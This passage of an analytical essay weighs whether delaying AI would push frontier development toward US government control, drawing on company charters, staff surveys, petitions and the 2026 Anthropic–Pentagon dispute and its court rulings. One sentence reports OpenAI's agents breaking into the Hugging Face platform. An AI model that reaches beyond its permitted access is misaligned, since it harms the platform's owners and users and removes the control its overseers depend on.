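Taking over the American companies would be very expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote. The government could buy only a company's AI laboratory, but at Google, for example, the laboratory's models are built into the search engine, the cloud business and much else, so separating them would damage the rest of the company.

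The president also lacks a clear legal power to seize a company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law allowing the seizure of AI companies, but it would then have to settle questions about intellectual property, legal liability and competition, which would probably take a long time, according to The Cairo Review.

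Even a lawful and affordable takeover might fail if the researchers left, as jhallard's scenario suggested. The government also has less reason to take that risk while it can get most of what it wants in other ways. The Cairo Review predicts that AI companies will end up like the defence industry, with private owners, government customers, security-cleared staff and priority for government orders in a crisis.

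One early reader of Cheng and Katzke's forecast objected that these obstacles matter only if officials see AI as an ordinary technology, and that a government that thought superintelligence was close would find the money and change the law. I think this is partly right. In September 2008, within days of the insurer AIG running out of cash, the US government took almost 80 per cent of the company in return for an emergency loan. But AIG needed rescuing, and its most important assets were contracts. A frightened government could find the money and change the law much more easily than it could make unwilling researchers do good work.

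The Cairo Review names four events that might bring Washington closer to a takeover:

- a model that crosses a widely recognised line in hacking, biology, strategic planning or AI research;
- a major training run or leap in capability that officials learn about too late;
- armed forces so dependent on frontier models that they demand guaranteed access and the power to override a supplier;
- a Chinese breakthrough, or evidence that a rival has combined frontier AI with its military in a way that threatens the American lead.

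Milder versions of some of these events have already happened. Mythos reached a new threshold in hacking ability, and the intelligence services already rely on commercial models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses was partly about whether the government could override a supplier. The government responded with reviews, an export order and a task force, so a takeover must require something more serious than anything that happened in 2026.

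If a delay stopped American companies from improving their models, they would be less likely to make a sudden leap that alarmed the US government into taking control. But a Chinese advance would alarm the government more, because the American lead would be shrinking. An international delay that China observed would reduce both risks.

### Speed against time

The events of 2026 suggest an argument against the worry that delaying AI would lead to state control. If alarming new models are what make governments take control, fast progress would bring state control sooner and a delay would postpone it. The June order followed Mythos, and the export directive came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. The September accord followed a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The administration did very little for more than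 a year before Mythos, so time alone does not seem to have been enough to make it act.

A government takeover of AI could come "sooner" by the calendar or at an earlier stage of AI development. A longtermist cares about who controls the decisive systems when they are built, whatever the year. If a delay postpones both the takeover and the decisive systems by five years, the same people end up in control. A delay makes state control less likely only if slower progress alarms governments less at a given level of capability.

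As a hypothetical example, suppose that five alarming leaps in capability separate today's models from the decisive systems, and that a delay increases the time needed to reach those systems from three years to six. The table shows the chance that the state has taken over by the time they arrive, under different assumptions about what causes takeovers.

| What causes a takeover | Over 3 years | Over 6 years |
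|---|---|---|
| Leaps in capability: a 10% chance at each, however fast they come | 41% | 41% |
| The passage of time: a 10% chance each year | 27% | 47% |
| Leaps that alarm officials more when they come fast: 10% at each over 3 years, 6% at each over 6 | 41% | 27% |
| Time and fast leaps together | 57% | 61% |

In the top row, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, at either speed, so the delay doesn't change who is in control at the end. If only time matters, the delay raises the chance of state control by 20 percentage points. If fast leaps are more alarming than slow ones, it lowers that chance by about 14 points. When both effects are present, they almost cancel out.

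Fast progress probably alarms officials because it gives them less warning and less time to understand what a model can do, which makes them more likely to use whatever legal powers they already have. The Cairo Review argues that the danger in the United States is that companies keep too much independence until a crisis forces a rushed intervention. If progress were slower, Congress might have time to set up a regulator that satisfied officials without a takeover. Anthropic has asked for something similar, a legal process through which the government could block unsafe releases on technical grounds.

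OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with the administration in advance, and officials asked it for a limited launch. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing, but it turned down a request to hold back Fable 5, and officials used export law against it. OpenAI's warning and cooperation may have produced the gentler response, but this is only one pair of cases, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Pentagon.

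Time may also matter. A state project takes years to set up, and some of what the US government built in 2026 has outlasted the alarm that prompted it. Fable 5 came back after 18 days, but the classified tests remained, and by December the task force was setting deadlines for internal controls at companies that had no restricted models at the time. If each scare leads to a new office that keeps its staff and budget, the state might go on gaining power between scares.

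Growing state control can also cause delay. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, for example, a regulator could order companies to slow down. Anyone who saw the control and the delay arrive together might easily think the delay had caused the control.

In 2026 AI became more capable as time passed, so that year alone cannot separate the effects of capability and time. If six months passed without an alarming model or incident and the government still gained new powers, that would suggest time matters by itself. If officials instead relaxed their controls, as they did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, alarm would look more important. If officials responded more harshly to dangerous capabilities that surprised them than to similar ones they saw coming, that would support the idea that speed makes a government takeover more likely.

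The answer depends on which powers count as control. The government could approve every AI release for the next ten years without running a state project. Better evidence of a state project would be public money for frontier training, a large government cluster built for that purpose, or leading researchers working under official direction. None of the 2026 measures provided any of these.

Numerical forecasts would also help, but the best-known forecasts don't give probabilities. Aschenbrenner gave a date without a probability, Cheng and Katzke gave neither, and The Cairo Review says only that the conditions for hard nationalisation are "still exceptional". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says he has been warning other technology executives for months that "we're going to be nationalized", but he is an interested party. A good estimate of the chance of nationalisation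 by 2030 would give only the baseline. To find the effect of a delay, forecasters would have to estimate the chance that a state directs the leading project when AI reaches some fixed level of ability, both if progress continues at its present speed and if a particular kind of pause comes first.

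## What do today's AI companies and their staff value?

A shift towards state control does harm only if a state would use the decisive systems worse than a company would. Longtermists who fear the shift often think the people who now run frontier AI are unusually good custodians, since many of those people take extinction seriously and say they are working for all of humanity. Schneier and Sanders point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both started new companies because they distrusted the existing ones, and that both groups claimed the public could trust them with the technology.

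A custodian of the far future needs somewhat different qualities from a good employer or an honest supplier. Four seem to matter most:

- Whose interests count. A developer may care about one nation, about all people, or also about other minds, such as animals and perhaps AI systems. Over millions of years, the citizens of any present nation will be a tiny share of those affected.
- Willingness to share power. If one group controls everything, nobody else can correct its mistakes.
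- Openness to changing one's moral views. Past societies were confident about practices that later generations found appalling, such as slavery, so fixing today's views for good would probably fix some bad ones.
- Attitude to catastrophic risk. Extinction would end the future, so a developer who accepts a 10 per cent chance of it is giving up about a tenth of whatever the future would have been worth.

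Openness to moral change is easy to overlook. Well-meaning rulers might use superintelligence to give everyone on Earth a long and happy life, and stop there. Some longtermists would consider that a disaster, because nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies outside the solar system, and the rulers would have decided what happens to it without much thought. If these longtermists are right, most companies and most governments would make the same mistake, and the gap between Vs and Vp in the earlier formula would be small compared with the value that both would fail to achieve.

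Not everyone will accept this standard. A patriot may think developers should put their own country first, and someone certain that their morality is right has little reason to share power.

### Charters and model documents

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that meant to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, it wrote that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that would unduly concentrate power. It also promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Few companies have made such an offer, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

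Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It also created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Google and Meta have nothing similar. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, so if either company built the decisive AI systems, one or two people could control them.

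The documents that describe how models should behave may matter more than charters. Developers train their models to follow these documents, and MacAskill's route to lock-in depends on the goals a developer gives its system. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic also wants Claude to approach moral questions with an open mind, and treats the question of whether Claude has interests that matter as unresolved. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, puts human safety and human rights first. It is mainly a guide to ranking instructions from OpenAI, businesses and users, and contains less about other minds or the far future.

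Anthropic's constitution is about as close to the yardstick as a longtermist could expect from a company. But it covers only the models Anthropic offers for general use, and the company says it has trained others for specialised purposes, so a version of Claude built for an intelligence agency might follow different rules. Anthropic can also rewrite the document at any time.

The companies' concern for all humanity also has a national slant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI over its rivals and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. When Google revised its AI principles in February 2025, its executives wrote that democracies should lead AI development. A longtermist could agree with both statements, but so could an American official.

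### What researchers and founders tell surveys

The staff's views are harder to establish because the most detailed surveys are several years old and none sampled only the leading companies.

A survey in autumn 2019 of 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences found that they trusted scientific and international organisations most to manage AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics.

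The following spring, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put similar questions to AI professionals at American companies. It emailed about 4,000 of them and received 160 replies, a response rate of 4 per cent. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38 per cent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

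The researchers described a hypothetical Pentagon contract and varied its purpose. Respondents most often said they would ask to join the project if it was for humanitarian relief and avoid it if it was for the battlefield. Whatever the purpose, resigning and protesting in public were among the least popular responses. CSET later compared these results with a second survey, and in both surveys most technology professionals were willing to do some Pentagon work.

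The answers about trust raise a problem for the custodian claim. More than three-quarters of the 75 people who answered the question trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest. Only a minority trusted American technology companies in general, the US government or the US military that much. Since the respondents worked for American AI companies, they cannot all have been right that their own employer was an exception. Praise for the companies as custodians often comes from people inside or close to them, who may be making the same mistake.

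In a 2018 survey, Americans as a whole trusted the military to develop AI in the public interest almost as much as they trusted university researchers, and more than any other body. AI professionals' distrust of military control may partly reflect their profession.

In a larger and newer survey, AI researchers seem much less worried about catastrophe than the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey with 4,260 respondents, all of whom had published AI papers. Asked what worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. About 4 per cent named alignment or control, and another 4 per cent named the concentration of power. One respondent feared what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do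 with AI, a worry that covers both private and military control.

The 3 per cent understates how many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, because someone can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about fraud next year. The survey also predates the major advances of 2026, and 77 per cent of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Even so, it suggests that strong concern about extinction is part of the culture at a few companies and is not common among AI researchers in general. A government or new company that hired AI researchers at random would find few who shared that concern.

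In 2017, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 American technology founders and executives. The group was liberal on redistribution and social questions and unusually internationalist, but disliked regulation, especially of labour, much as Republicans do. Their concern for people abroad fits the yardstick well, but their dislike of regulation fits it badly, because accepting outside limits is part of sharing power. Few of them ran AI companies, and some leaders' politics have changed since. Elon Musk, who has said he used to vote for Democrats, spent more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024.

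### Protests and petitions

Some employees have also protested against their companies' military work. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to recognise objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But even then, protest did not always work. Aiken and colleagues recall that Microsoft staff asked the company that year to drop its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and that Microsoft kept the bid and won.

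The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses set off new protests in February 2026. Staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same uses that Anthropic had refused. The Decoder initially counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand. More than 100 Google AI staff sent similar demands to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The open letter's organisers did not work for either company, according to Engadget, but all the signatories worked for one of them.

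In April about 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 20 of them were directors or vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google could not see how the armed forces used its models on sealed-off classified networks, so it would have to rely on trust alone. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted them as writing that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". The first concern is close to the longtermist worry about power concentration.

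By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, according to Fortune (2026). That is a third of the number who signed in 2018, when Google was about half its present size, though the company has since closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff used for organising.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 petition about losing control of AI, drew more signatures than the 2026 letters about military work, and its signatories were more senior. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down AI research once AI systems do most of it. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

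akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. All other employers together supplied 18, so very few can have come from xAI. Google has many times more employees than Anthropic, which makes the difference between their staffs larger than the totals suggest, although part of it may just reflect how the petition spread. Nearly a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous, so some people apparently saw a risk in signing even after their own bosses had done so.

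Some staff would go further. Cappelletti names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, among the employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence in September. Scholz, speaking only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. These employees are probably not typical. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many signatories of the July petition, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only a reliable way to slow or stop AI development in case they needed it.

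### What the companies have done

Executives decide what a company does, and at three of the largest AI developers they have dropped restrictions on military use. OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, after forbidding military use. Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic had never ruled out all military work, and in 2024 it made exceptions to its rules so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

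People who trust democratic armed forces may approve of these reversals, but they show that executives can evidently drop a published ban whenever they want. They also reduce the difference between private and state control, because a company that builds models for the armed forces already serves some of the purposes that opponents of a military project fear.

OpenAI has also changed its corporate form. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, with capped returns for investors, to raise more money than donors would give. It later proposed to end the non-profit's control of that arm. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI staff, asked California's attorney general to intervene. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they warned of a "palpable threat" to the mission. OpenAI dropped the proposal but removed the cap on investors'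 returns. Since October 2025 the for-profit arm has been a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit owns about a quarter of it and appoints its board. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the next year.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its executives argued that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead.

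OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to list their shares on the stock market, and Schneier and Sanders describe the buzz about trillion-dollar valuations that followed. Directors of a benefit corporation may still put its purpose ahead of profit after a listing. But most people buy shares to make money, and employees who hold shares in a listed company can watch their wealth rise and fall every day.

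### Are they unusually good custodians?

The best evidence that staff at today's AI companies care about safety is their openness about catastrophic risk. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. People who believe this have a strong personal reason to be careful. Most other AI researchers surveyed in 2024 did not share their main worry, so a new project would not automatically have staff like them.

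But it is strange for people who hold that belief to keep building. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks attributed this to "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise win. Another colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned because he no longer thought anyone could develop the technology safely. These companies attract people who are concerned about risk but tend to lose the most concerned, and each such resignation leaves the remaining staff, on average, a little more willing to continue.

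Executives say they would support slowing down if others did too. Senator Bernie Sanders's office collected remarks from the winter of 2025–26 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said much the same about other countries. By July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among leading developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. They may be right, but Conant said the same about the atomic bomb in 1941, and any general in charge of a military AI project would say it too. A longtermist who prefers the companies because they worry about risk has to explain why that worry would affect executives' decisions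 more than a general's, when both would keep going for the same reason.

The narrow social background of AI researchers is another weakness. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81 per cent of respondents were men and 71 per cent had doctorates. Background seems to affect what researchers notice, since 8 per cent of the women named bias as their main worry, against 4 per cent of the men. The leading American companies also draw much of their staff from around San Francisco. A group like that might miss moral mistakes that a more varied one would catch. It might also care more than most voters about animals, digital minds or people not yet born, so its narrowness could raise or lower the yardstick.

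"Private control" also covers very different companies. The leader when the decisive systems arrive could be Anthropic, with its trust and its constitution, or a company controlled by one founder, where hardly any staff signed the petitions. Vp is an average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely each company is to lead. Someone who pictures only Anthropic's alignment researchers when comparing companies with states will set Vp too high.

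Overall, the custodian claim has real support on catastrophic risk and, in the companies' own documents, on whose interests count, though that support comes mainly from Anthropic and parts of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The claim is weakest on sharing power, where the evidence is mostly promises, some of which the companies have already rewritten, and where staff who object have rarely overruled their executives since 2018.

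### Values would change during a delay

People who argue against delay often assume that today's companies, with today's values, would build the decisive systems if nobody interfered. A delay would leave the same companies in place for longer, but it would not keep their values fixed. The direction of the documented changes mostly supports Schneier and Sanders, who argue that market incentives have already captured both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies now guard investors' future gains instead of the public interest. Their claim is too sweeping, though, because many of the companies' staff still sign petitions against their employers' commercial interests.

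AI companies have also changed their commitments quickly. OpenAI lasted a little over three years as a pure non-profit. Anthropic's promise to stop training without guaranteed safeguards lasted about two and a half years, and Google's ban on weapons work lasted less than seven. A six-month pause would probably leave most such commitments as they are, while a ten-year ban would last longer than any of these did. These are all commitments that failed, so they exaggerate how fragile commitments are in general. Anthropic's two limits on military use survived heavy pressure from the Pentagon in early 2026.

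Whether a delay would speed up the drift depends on how the delay is designed. If it cut companies' income while exempting defence work, their executives would have to rely more on the Pentagon, and staff who disliked that would leave. If it bound every serious competitor, it would remove the reason that Marks, Hassabis and Amodei give for continuing despite the risk, and companies might become more careful. A long delay would give company founders time to retire or sell, and nobody can say much about what their replacements would value.

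Under the earlier formula, a change in the companies' values during the delay could determine whether the delay helps or harms. In the first invented case, company control was worth 60 points and the total effect was −1.5. If the companies' values also declined during the delay, so that company control was worth 55 points, the total would be −4.25, and most of the loss would come from futures in which no government had taken over. If the delay instead made the companies more careful, so that company control was worth 65, the total would be +1.25, even though the delay made state control more likely by the same amount.

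## What do military and intelligence institutions value?

An AI company's values come mainly from its executives, owners and staff. In an army, the law defines the task, elected politicians choose the aims, and the people who carry them out may disagree with both. A general can care more about foreign civilians than the president does and still have to follow the president's lawful orders. So anyone who expects military control to be worse needs to know whether the problem is the army's legal mandate, its members or the politicians who command it.

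### The mandate

American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Their job is to protect one country, which conflicts with the part of the yardstick about whose interests count. The law of war reduces this conflict somewhat, because it forbids attacks that would harm civilians of any nationality out of proportion to the military gain.

The mandate does better on sharing power. The US armed forces accept civilian control and have never seized power. But this tradition protects the country from its generals much more than from a president who commands them. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, though a president who could use AI systems in their place would no longer need their consent.

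The armed forces are mostly as open to moral change as their commanders are. Truman ordered them to desegregate in 1948, and they had largely done so by the mid-1950s, a decade before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. They also carried out orders to open service to transgender people in 2016, restrict it in 2019, reopen it in 2021 and restrict it again in 2025.

### The Pentagon's rules on AI

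In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" meant people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The intelligence agencies adopted a similar list that July. These are sensible rules for using a tool, but they barely address who should hold power or the long-run future.

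The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review some weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

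Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the tone in an AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Under the heading of responsible AI, he told the department to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" or with usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave the department 180 days to make every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

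The strategy does not mention the 2020 principles, so it neither keeps nor cancels them, but Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The weapons directive is also in doubt. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it in a memorandum he signed on 5 June. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 2023 directive was still in force that summer, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and noted that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

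When Hegseth wrote about imperfect alignment, he was discussing how fast to give existing models to troops, where poor alignment might mean a planning tool that gives bad advice. His remark is weak evidence about how the department would train a system that could escape human control, but it does show that the department's leaders lean toward speed when it conflicts with caution.

### What officers and soldiers think

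The best-known comparison of American officers with civilian leaders is a survey the Triangle Institute for Security Studies ran in 1998 and 1999. It covered several thousand people, including officers at staff and war colleges, prominent civilians and members of the public. Nearly two-thirds of the officers were Republicans. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi later used the data to show that officers were less willing than civilian leaders who had not served in the military to use force for goals such as protecting human rights abroad, but wanted fewer limits on force once the country was fighting. Most officers also thought they should insist on certain matters, such as the rules of engagement, rather than only advise, as strict civilian control would require.

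Officers are also a minority of the armed forces. Jason Dempsey, an Army officer, surveyed more than 1,000 soldiers in 2004 and found that enlisted soldiers' politics were much closer to the public's than officers' were. In a 2020 *Military Times* poll of 1,018 active-duty readers, about half had an unfavourable view of Trump, then their commander-in-chief, though respondents may not be typical of the troops.

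Some evidence of how American troops value foreigners' interests comes from a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq by an Army mental health team. About four in ten would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. That is alarming, but these troops were living in a war zone, and American civilians, who elect the military's commander-in-chief, have given similar answers from home. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of the public about an imaginary war with Iran, and about 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

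Few studies cover AI in particular. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges in 2023 and found that they often supported adopting military AI without fully trusting it. They trusted it more when a human supervised it and when its purpose was not lethal. The sample was small and unusually senior. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 Australian officer cadets, many of whom were reluctant to serve beside weapons that could kill without a human decision. Both groups seem to have shared much the same worry as Anthropic in its later dispute with the Pentagon. The surveys measured trust in weapons, not views on extinction, digital minds or the far future.

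### Whom the public trusts

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 about their trust in AI developers. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military and 50 per cent in university researchers. Facebook ranked last, with about four in ten having no confidence in it.

That was before ChatGPT and the dispute of 2026, but more recent polls on institutions in general show a similar gap. In Gallup's June 2025 poll, 62 per cent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, against 24 per cent for large technology companies. But in the Reagan Foundation's surveys, the share with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70 per cent in 2018 to about half by the mid-2020s. People may trust the armed forces for winning wars or staying out of politics, so these figures are poor evidence that the public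 would want them to build a superintelligence. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that most Americans share longtermists' preference for companies.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The two sets of values conflicted directly in the dispute over Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

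American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. The company's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits, because it could neither see how the department used the model nor stop that use.

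In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for all its staff. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept the two. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for each:

- **Surveillance.** The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, and the law had not caught up.
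- **Weapons.** Current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. Amodei thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, and he had offered to help make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

The first is a lasting objection about political power. The second is mostly an engineering judgement that better models could overturn.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed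 out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

Trump responded the next day by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He formalised the supply-chain label on 3 March, and the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

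Officials did not behave as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA began using Mythos. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several others signed contracts with the department (Gizmodo, *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*). As of September, the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

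### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth's central argument was that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid any use of AI it dislikes, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. When he argued that some surveillance was legal only because the law was out of date, he was asking to forbid something elected legislators had so far allowed.

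The department also worried about how the limits would work in practice. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of them. If that account is right, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a technology executive's permission. Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company attributed the episode to a misunderstanding.

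Even if Anthropic never interfered, the department would depend on a supplier that retrains its product every few months and might change its mind. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A principle that lets suppliers restrict military use would also have to work for companies with other politics. A future supplier might forbid the army to use its model in defence of Taiwan, and people who supported Anthropic might then favour civilian control. Longtermists who fear power concentration should take this seriously, because a company whose model the armed forces cannot do without would have power over war and peace without any mandate from voters.

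Anthropic never claimed the right to decide what the armed forces did with other companies' models. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to a rival. On this view, Anthropic was a supplier declining to sell something, as companies in a market economy are ordinarily free to do.

The company also had a good reply to the claim that the law is enough. The executive branch's lawyers interpret the law first, and the courts may take years to correct them. The NSA collected the phone records of most Americans for years under a reading of the law that a federal appeals court rejected in 2015. "Any lawful use" could therefore permit mass surveillance until somebody outside the government learned of it and won a case.

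The government has the stronger argument about who should set national policy, but Anthropic has the stronger one about whether a company must take part. The department could have respected both positions by buying another model. Instead, after Anthropic refused, the government tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company at all, which counts against it. That conduct is evidence about the values of Trump and Hegseth, but much weaker evidence about the values of officers. Some former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

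### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the measures in March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it worried about the chain of command. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. She struck down the label under the first law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott.

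A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second label. In April it declined to suspend the label during an active military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

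The two rulings can both stand because the laws define risk differently. The first law covers an adversary who might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. The second, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not switch off a deployed model, but the majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

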